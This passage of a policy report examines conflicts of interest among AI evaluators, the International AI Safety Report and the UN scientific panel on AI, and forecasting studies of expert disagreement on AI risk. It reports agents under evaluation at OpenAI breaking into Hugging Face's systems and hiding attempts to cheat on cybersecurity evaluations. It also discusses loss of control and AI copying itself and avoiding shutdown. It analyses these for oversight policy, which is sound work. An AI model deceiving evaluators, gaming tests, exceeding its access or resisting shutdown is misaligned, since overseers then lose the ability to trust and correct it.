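The letter cited AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, as an example of terms that developers and evaluators could adopt. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR's staff contributed to the standard, and METR has also helped AI companies develop their safety policies. METR has thus advised companies, assessed them, and helped write rules for its own independence. In a field this small, it would be hard to find authors who knew the work and had no such overlapping roles.

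Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1's conditions for a credible outside evaluation. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They should decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A checklist covers the test conditions and possible conflicts of interest.

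Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but SecureBio had four. Its completed checklist disclosed the shortfall, so readers could give less weight to a reassuring result, but the evaluation still went ahead. In practice, AEF-1 works better as a form of disclosure than as a minimum standard.

The sharpest published criticism is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science and finds large gaps.

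| Tie to an AI company | How AEF-1 treats it, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|
| Evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | the checklist asks about it |
| Staff recently left the developer, used to consult for it, or are discussing a job there | no specific question |
| The developer controls the evaluator's organisation or finances | not allowed |
| A competitor controls the evaluator | not expressly barred, though the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding |
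| An evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer | no specific question |
| The evaluator hopes for access to the next model | not addressed |
| The evaluator's donors own stakes in AI companies | no disclosure required |

Leaving out recent jobs is the hardest omission to defend. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. A METR report that assessed OpenAI credited a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and later co-authored a Transluce evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

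The prospect of a future job can matter as much, given what AI companies pay. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company. The assessment was published shortly before Anthropic went public in November 2026. METR correctly answered "No" to the form's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR disclosed more than the form required.

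An evaluator may also be partly owned by a competitor of the company it tests. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

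Bak-Coleman concludes that the standard makes evaluations that companies have captured look independent. The examples show that evaluators have ties to companies, but they don't establish capture, because none shows an evaluator changing or withholding a finding to please a company. They do show that a reader cannot rule out capture from the checklist alone, and a few extra questions would fix much of this problem.

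Adan and colleagues identify a more basic limit for small countries. AEF-1 assesses evaluators who already have access and does not help others obtain it.

### Remedies when there are few experts

Disclosing an evaluator's ties is the easiest remedy and excludes nobody. Readers learn that bias is possible but not how large it is, and in a country with five specialists they may have no other expert to consult. Disclosure still helps because a foreign reviewer can then look hardest at the parts of the work that those ties could have affected.

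Recusal, meaning that people with a conflict step aside, works well only in a large field. Suppose that 70% of specialists have had a relevant tie in the past four years and that a government wants a panel of three people without one. If ties are independent, a country with 30 specialists would have about a 0.2% chance of not finding three, while a country with six would have a 74% chance. The 70% is invented but plausible, since Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

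Strictly excluding experts with ties to interested parties can also make an assessment less accurate. Suppose an expert's estimates of a model's success rate are typically off by 5 percentage points at random, and the expert's ties bias those estimates by 4 points in one direction. The total error is typically √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points. An unconnected novice with a random error of 10 points would be less accurate. A government may still prefer the novice if the public would reject anything the expert signed, but it should recognize that it is accepting a less accurate assessment.

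Partial recusal loses less expertise than full recusal. Under the rules of two American heart associations, a panel member with a tie to a relevant company may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A small country could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how a test works and leave the conclusion to others. Courts have had to consider how far ties to companies should disqualify experts on medicines. According to Reuters, AI companies also want evaluators embedded at one laboratory to be barred from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

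Pooled funding would change how evaluators are paid, but not who they are. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help to start. An evaluator paid from it would have less reason to favour one company, but would still have reason to be lenient towards the industry if the industry controlled the fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) accordingly treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. Even with a well-designed fund, developers would still control evaluators' access to their models.

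Governments can take away some of that control. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers that commission an audit normally choose the auditor, so the commercial tie may remain. California has gone further and created a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes such organisations, argues that without government oversight evaluators may start approving everything to keep their clients. A small country could use another government's register instead of building its own, provided it could see the conflict-of-interest rules behind it.

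Mixed teams use experts with conflicts of interest instead of excluding them. If two experts have the random and biased errors described above, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 5.3 points when their biases run in the same direction, and by about 3.5 when the biases run in opposite directions and cancel. Real biases won't cancel so neatly, but the example suggests pairing an American evaluator with a Chinese one, or a tester funded by a developer with one funded by donors who fear AI. Each should record a result before seeing the other's, and the team should publish both, because otherwise the two may simply negotiate a number.

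Replication requires the least trust of the remedies, because a second evaluator can find an error without knowing the first one's motives. It also depends the most on which model is being tested. A Nordic university could download R1-0528 and repeat CAISI's jailbreaking test with its own requests and Nordic reviewers, and neither the US government nor DeepSeek could prevent it. The university would need OpenAI's permission to repeat SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra with the same access.

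## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Countries that cannot repeat an evaluation can still read summaries of the findings, which two international groups write. One is the team behind the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body with 40 members that published its first report in July 2026. Both resemble the UN's climate panel, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named as an inspiration for the Safety Report's rules. Neither group tests models or makes policy recommendations.

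### Who controls the Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it and promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home, according to the UK government (2025). The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

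The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founding rules. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording. Countries that attended the summit each nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The Chair tries to bring these advisers to a consensus and decides alone if that fails. Advisers who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government can therefore have an objection published through its nominee, but it cannot have text removed without the Chair's agreement.

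These rules covered only the first report, but the second kept the same hierarchy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people and an advisory panel that gave "technical feedback only". Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the draft, and the writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate. Under a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any contributor or any supporting government, so a country whose nominee took part is still free to ignore it.

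### How the text handles loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think catastrophe implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

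The International AI Safety Report then traces the dispute to three questions: whether systems will become capable enough to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use those capabilities to cause harm, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. These questions help a reader see why two experts disagree. They resemble the earlier three-step calculation that separated the imagined Nordic pessimist and sceptic.

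However, the passage doesn't show how many experts hold each view, or which views the countries' nominees hold. "Varies greatly" could describe an even split or a few dissenters on one side. The 2026 edition added forecasts on other questions but gave no probabilities in its account of this dispute. A Norwegian minister who consulted that edition after reading the Svenska Dagbladet survey could not tell whether the Chalmers mathematicians' 60–80% was a common estimate or an extreme one.

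The International AI Safety Report was firmer about current AI systems. In February it judged that they showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, mostly in laboratories, but could not yet operate by themselves for long enough to cause it. That summer, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, was the first of the two groups to publish an assessment of the attack.

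### The UN panel's mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require an annual report and allow extra briefs on particular subjects. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

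Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the idea of a panel but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

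The American delegate refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported, and said the selection of the panel's members was not transparent. Two Americans still joined the panel. The first objection overstates the panel's power, because the panel can only write reports. But it presents them at an annual meeting of governments, whose co-chairs must look for common priorities in governing AI, and a government that opposes any global rules could reasonably see this as a first step toward them. The second objection is stronger, because a published list of criteria does not explain why one qualified candidate was chosen over another.

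The disclosure rules became stricter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft by the UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The adopted text requires disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout a member's term. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, so outside readers have to trust that the UN checks them. It also sets no rule for when a member must step aside.

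The Assembly could have given governments more influence over the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended letting a separate council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The adopted design doesn't require UN approval of the panel's findings. This protects the scientists' independence, but governments can more easily disown findings they never approved.

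### The preliminary report and the September brief

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months. The report describes its content as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa said the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific agreement (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

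The consensus rule hides some of the disagreement that the panel is supposed to document. If 12 of the 40 members doubted a finding, the panel could omit it, soften it until they accepted it, or print it under the general disclaimer, and readers could not tell which it had done. The preliminary report states that the risk of loss of control grows significantly as systems gain autonomy and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. That passage does not mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible. The panel's examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include the effects of AI on jobs but not loss of control.

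On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that humans could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal that conflicts with their intentions, can act on that goal, and operates somewhere that gives it the chance. He said that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions closely match the three factors in the February Safety Report.

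dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period examined. Some concealed their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. The panel drew the simple lesson that OpenAI had neglected basic security, and the more worrying one that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to take uncertainty about the risk as reassurance.

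The brief defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. Under the brief's definition, humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, while the Safety Report's definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack ended, so it does not meet the Safety Report's definition, but a minister could argue that it met the brief's. Two governments could therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether humans had lost control, each citing a text that Bengio had helped to lead.

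| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | the Chair | the Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| Final wording | the Chair | the 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Role of governments | nominate advisers who comment on drafts | nominate candidates, vote on the list, give views to the co-chairs |
| Treatment of dissent | competing views in the text; founding rules allow advisers a footnote or an appendix | a disclaimer that members need not endorse every point |
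| Conflicts of interest | founding rules call for transparency about contributors' interests | members must disclose conflicts, but the UN need not publish them |
| Subject | emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |

### What a country with few specialists gains

The UN panel has more places for countries that rarely take part in testing than the advisory panel listed in the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight members are from Africa, and Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each. The Safety Report's advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, only three of them African, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes nominees from China and India, though neither country belongs to the Network, but none from the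 United States or any Nordic country. The only Nordic member of the UN panel is from Finland, so Norway has no place on either panel.

Members of the UN panel serve as individual experts rather than as representatives of their countries. They promise not to take instructions from any government, and the resolution doesn't require them to live or work in the country they are listed under. The Safety Report's nominees, by contrast, are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025 Canada's nominee was Mona Nemer, its chief science adviser, who could presumably take a concern about a draft straight to ministers. Australia's place was vacant at the time.

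Participation also takes up the time of scarce experts. The UN panel held a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual meetings to finish its preliminary report. In a country with a small specialist community, this work may occupy one of the few people who could have advised the government during that time.

Experts can also make contacts without holding a national seat. Fredrik Heintz was a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, and Anders Sandberg reviewed it informally. A few months later, they emphasised very different things in public: Heintz called the threat to humanity low, while Sandberg urged decision-makers not to wait for a catastrophe as proof. This is weak evidence about how working on the report affected their views, because it covers only two people and nobody recorded what they thought beforehand.

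A country with no seat at all benefits mainly from the text of the preliminary report, which the UN sent to all 193 member states. An official who wants money for a national institute can quote the report's finding that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also suggests regional institutes and secondments for regulators, which cost less than building everything at home.

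A global summary cannot replace national data. The panel cites a study in which employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A Danish minister who relied on the American figure would be preparing for a fall in employment that Danish data had not yet shown.

### Where their evidence comes from

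Both groups depend on tests that other people run. The UN panel acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models. If a company refuses to let AISI test a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, neither group has AISI's results to draw on. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so its brief on the Hugging Face attack presumably relied on what OpenAI and outside investigators had disclosed.

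Bengio and colleagues used AISI's tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o to show how well models could replicate themselves, although the developers had already replaced both models with stronger ones. AISI also supplied nine of the fourteen people in the Safety Report's secretariat. The secretariat has no authority over the wording, and the AISI result was mixed rather than alarming. But the Safety Report is not a fully independent second opinion for readers who distrust AISI.

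The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel are also poor checks on each other. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel. The panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report for several central claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, as it is for evaluators who share software.

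### Citation without much sign of influence

The clearest parliamentary record of the first full Safety Report is a letter of 29 January 2025, with which the British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent the report to Chi Onwurah's House of Commons committee. The letter shows that Parliament received the findings but not that they changed policy, and it opened with a plan for economic growth through AI that the government had announced earlier that month.

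Other governments have also publicised the report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes its aims and lists the Australians who contributed. The most substantial documented use of the Safety Report is by the UN panel, which used it as a source for another advisory text. A citation shows that the writers found a source respectable, but is not enough to show that it changed their conclusions. No government appears to have publicly credited either group with a specific change to a law or national strategy.

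That is weak evidence against influence, especially for the UN panel, whose first report was only five months old in December. The influence of a text without recommendations is also hard to trace, because governments can use it to support different aims. In forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, the British minister Kanishka Narayan linked it to trust, adoption and prosperity, while the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw stressed openness and fair access to computing power. Both could accept the same findings without changing their priorities.

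The September brief came out on the day Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and Guterres welcomed both. The Call's text must have been ready by then, so the published brief cannot have prompted it, though both were responses to the same attack.

### Speed, authorship and extreme risk

An annual report can fall behind its subject within months. The February edition said that most evidence of worrying behaviour came from laboratories, and by September the UN panel had a case from a company's live systems. Both groups have tried to publish faster. Bengio's team issued a "Key Update" between editions, in October 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel's brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A fuller UN report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous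 potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Faster work leaves less time for review, and the panel released its September brief as an unedited advance version.

As Chair, Bengio selects everyone who writes the Safety Report, so a critic might expect his concern about AI to shape the result. The 2026 contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of human extinction. Inviting people who disagree with him is a safeguard, but it doesn't give them control over the conclusions. The UN panel spreads power more widely, but its selection process is more political. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

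Industry ties are a concern for both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. The front matter of the 2026 Safety Report lists contributors' affiliations but not their shares, grants or consulting work. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. One panel member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, and a salary is usually a stronger tie than a shared donor. The panel's harsh assessment of OpenAI is evidence that it can criticise a developer, though Barral, who works for a rival company, had little reason to object.

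Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this definition into policy, including its omission of those people. The report partly answers this objection by attributing decisions about training data, safeguards and release to private firms, but lawmakers may borrow the definition without reading the chapters that qualify it.

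People who worry most about present harms can object that the 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on emerging risks. Its writers replied that the UN panel covers these broader concerns. The UN panel may disappoint people who think catastrophe is close. On the day of the September brief, Barral called investing in fear "not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. This distinction is more useful to a government with few specialists than an average of expert opinion, because it shows which claims new evidence could soon settle.

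### The Ottawa discussion

In June 2026, days after the United States forced Anthropic's newest models offline, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report. Much of the conversation was about power, and participants wanted a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to set safety rules separately from the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

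One adviser thought nothing would happen if the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the necessary chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant said that staff at American AI companies wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust their own government. The meeting's rules barred BetaKit from identifying the speakers, so that claim is impossible to check.

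The meeting is evidence that the report gave people from several organisations a reason to meet, but not that the idea of a coalition came from the report. Britain had already publicly sought partners among middle powers in April, and it hosted both the meeting and part of the report's secretariat. The report also could not solve the participants' main problem, because agreeing about the risks of AI does not supply Canada with chips. At the G7 summit in France that same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

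## Experiments on whether debate and evidence bring experts together

Scientific panels can describe a disagreement about AI risk, but they don't try to resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice tried to resolve it by having people with opposing views debate for weeks or months. Both attempts predate the national AI institutes, and neither brought the two sides much closer.

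### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had about 170 participants. Half were specialists from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants first made forecasts alone and then joined teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, let them argue again and collected new individual forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

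The Forecasting Research Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so it offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the two groups disagreed most about AI.

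| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI specialists) | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast about the distant future would not harm their reputations for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

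The format may also have been at fault. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent partly on other subjects was too little time to absorb them.

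The estimates are also less reliable than they look. When the institute asked members of the public to state the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

### The adversarial collaboration

The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), addressed some of these complaints. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute. The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had only 22 participants, all chosen because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers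 and generalists who knew the subject.

The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
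|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting a sixth increase that corrected a typing error. The experiment had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating.

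Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found in a separate survey that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried, but more reading might not change their minds. The typical sceptic in the collaboration spent 80 hours on the project, read material recommended by the other side and remained at about 0.1%. The 2025 survey's result may arise partly because worried people choose to read about safety.

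The study tested the sceptics' openness to persuasion more thoroughly than that of the concerned participants, who typically spent 31 hours on the study and had no equivalent reading list. Open Philanthropy, which funds Langsikt, paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. A sample of 22 people recruited this way is enough to show that long debate sometimes fails, but not to estimate how often it does.

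The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing and whether people would keep control during this century.

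Their estimates also don't show how far they disagreed about policy. The median forecasts of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were 1% and 32%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of such an event should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### The search for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, usually questions that would be answered by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour on each of four.

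For each possible crux, a participant estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers then worked out what the participant should believe after a "no". If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is a "yes", then:

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*U* | not *C*)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that this would raise the risk to 28%. For her estimates to be consistent, she must put the risk at about 15.7% if AI does not do this by then.

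Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would be expected to change one person's view, and separately by how much it would be expected to reduce disagreement between two people. Both measures account for how likely each answer is. An AI that killed increasing numbers of people in two separate events would alarm sceptics, but they thought this so unlikely that the question ranked low. In a related project, reported in *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which experts arrange such questions in a branching diagram, so that each answer leads to further questions.

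The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a test. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question would be expected to reduce disagreement more than any other.

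A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate would stay at 25% after a "yes" and fall to about 23% after a "no". These medians come from different people, so they don't fit the formula exactly. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time.

The effect is clearer in the forecasts of one pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairs by how much this question would reduce their disagreement, and Blake and Yael were the median pair.

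| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluator finds the dangerous abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No such finding by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A finding of danger would push them further apart. They would converge only if the evaluators found nothing, mainly because Yael would worry less. Taking both possibilities into account, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Several findings together might do more, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

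Both groups thought that whether the US government would require tests before release was uninformative. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate at all after learning that such a law had passed. However, the result of a test could lead some participants to change their estimates.

### Why shared evidence can widen a gap

Two people can accept the same evidence, reason correctly and still move further apart in percentage points. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, here the probability that a danger is real divided by the probability that it is not. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

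Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of a danger at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 20%. An evaluator then reports a result that both consider four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic's odds rise from 1/999 to 4/999 (a probability of about 0.4%), and the concerned expert's rise from 1/4 to 1 (50%). The concerned expert's odds remain about 250 times the sceptic's, but the gap between their probabilities grows from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

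More findings of the same strength would eventually bring them together, after first driving them further apart.

| Findings | Sceptic | Concerned expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| 1 | 0.4% | 50% | 49.6 points |
| 3 | 6.0% | 94.1% | 88.1 points |
| 5 | 50.6% | 99.6% | 49.0 points |
| 8 | 98.5% | over 99.9% | 1.5 points |

This works only if the findings are independent, unlike results from institutes that share software.

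Reassuring evidence narrows the gap. If a result is four times as likely when there is no danger as when there is, the concerned expert's estimate falls from 20% to about 6% and the sceptic's from 0.1% to 0.025%. The gap shrinks at once to about six points. But short tests rarely provide strong reassurance.

People may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Blake's figures imply that the evaluator's finding would be only 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe were coming as if it weren't, while Yael's imply about 1.5 times. The median sceptic's rise from 0.1% to 1% implies about 10 times. Repeating the test more carefully can't settle this, because people disagree about what the result means.

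*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues against using single probabilities, because most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance. In its example, a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A range like this might suit the Nordic experts who refused to give Svenska Dagbladet a number. It would also show whether new evidence had narrowed their uncertainty, even if the midpoint stayed the same.

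### Agreeing on the meaning of a test in advance

People who interpret a result only after seeing it can usually find a reason to keep their old opinion. Adversarial collaboration tries to prevent this by making opponents agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. In psychology, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes opposing scientists designing decisive tests together. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, reports two preregistered American studies, with 6,181 participants in total, on whether political ideology affects how people update their beliefs on evidence. Psychologists can collect such data in months, but researchers cannot test human extinction by experiment.

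Governments can still agree in advance on how to respond to a test of a narrower question. Suppose two governments follow the earlier decision rule and act against a danger if they put its probability above 5%. One puts it at 0.1% and waits, while the other puts it at 20% and acts. They commission a test that detects the danger 80% of the time if it is real and raises a false alarm 1.5% of the time if it is not.

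| Test result | Sceptical government | Concerned government |
|---|---|---|
| Danger found | 5.1%: acts | 93%: acts |
| Danger not found | 0.02%: waits | 4.8%: waits |

The governments choose the same policy whatever the result, even though their estimates are 88 percentage points apart after a positive one. With a weaker test that raised false alarms 5% of the time, a positive result would raise the sceptical government's estimate only to about 1.6%. It would still wait, so the two policies would differ. Before paying for a proposed test, the two governments can work through these figures to see whether it could change either one's decision.

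The hard part is agreeing on the error rates. Evaluators can estimate a hacking test's error rates by running it on models whose abilities they already know, but they have no comparable way to check a test for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The parties also need to agree on definitions and on who will apply them. One participant in the collaboration called their own forecast on a related question "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging. Two governments that promised to act on any "loss of control" could have disagreed about whether the Hugging Face attack counted, since the Safety Report and the UN panel define the term differently.

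### Whether views converged as AI improved

AI advanced faster after 2022 than either the superforecasters or the specialists in the tournament had expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

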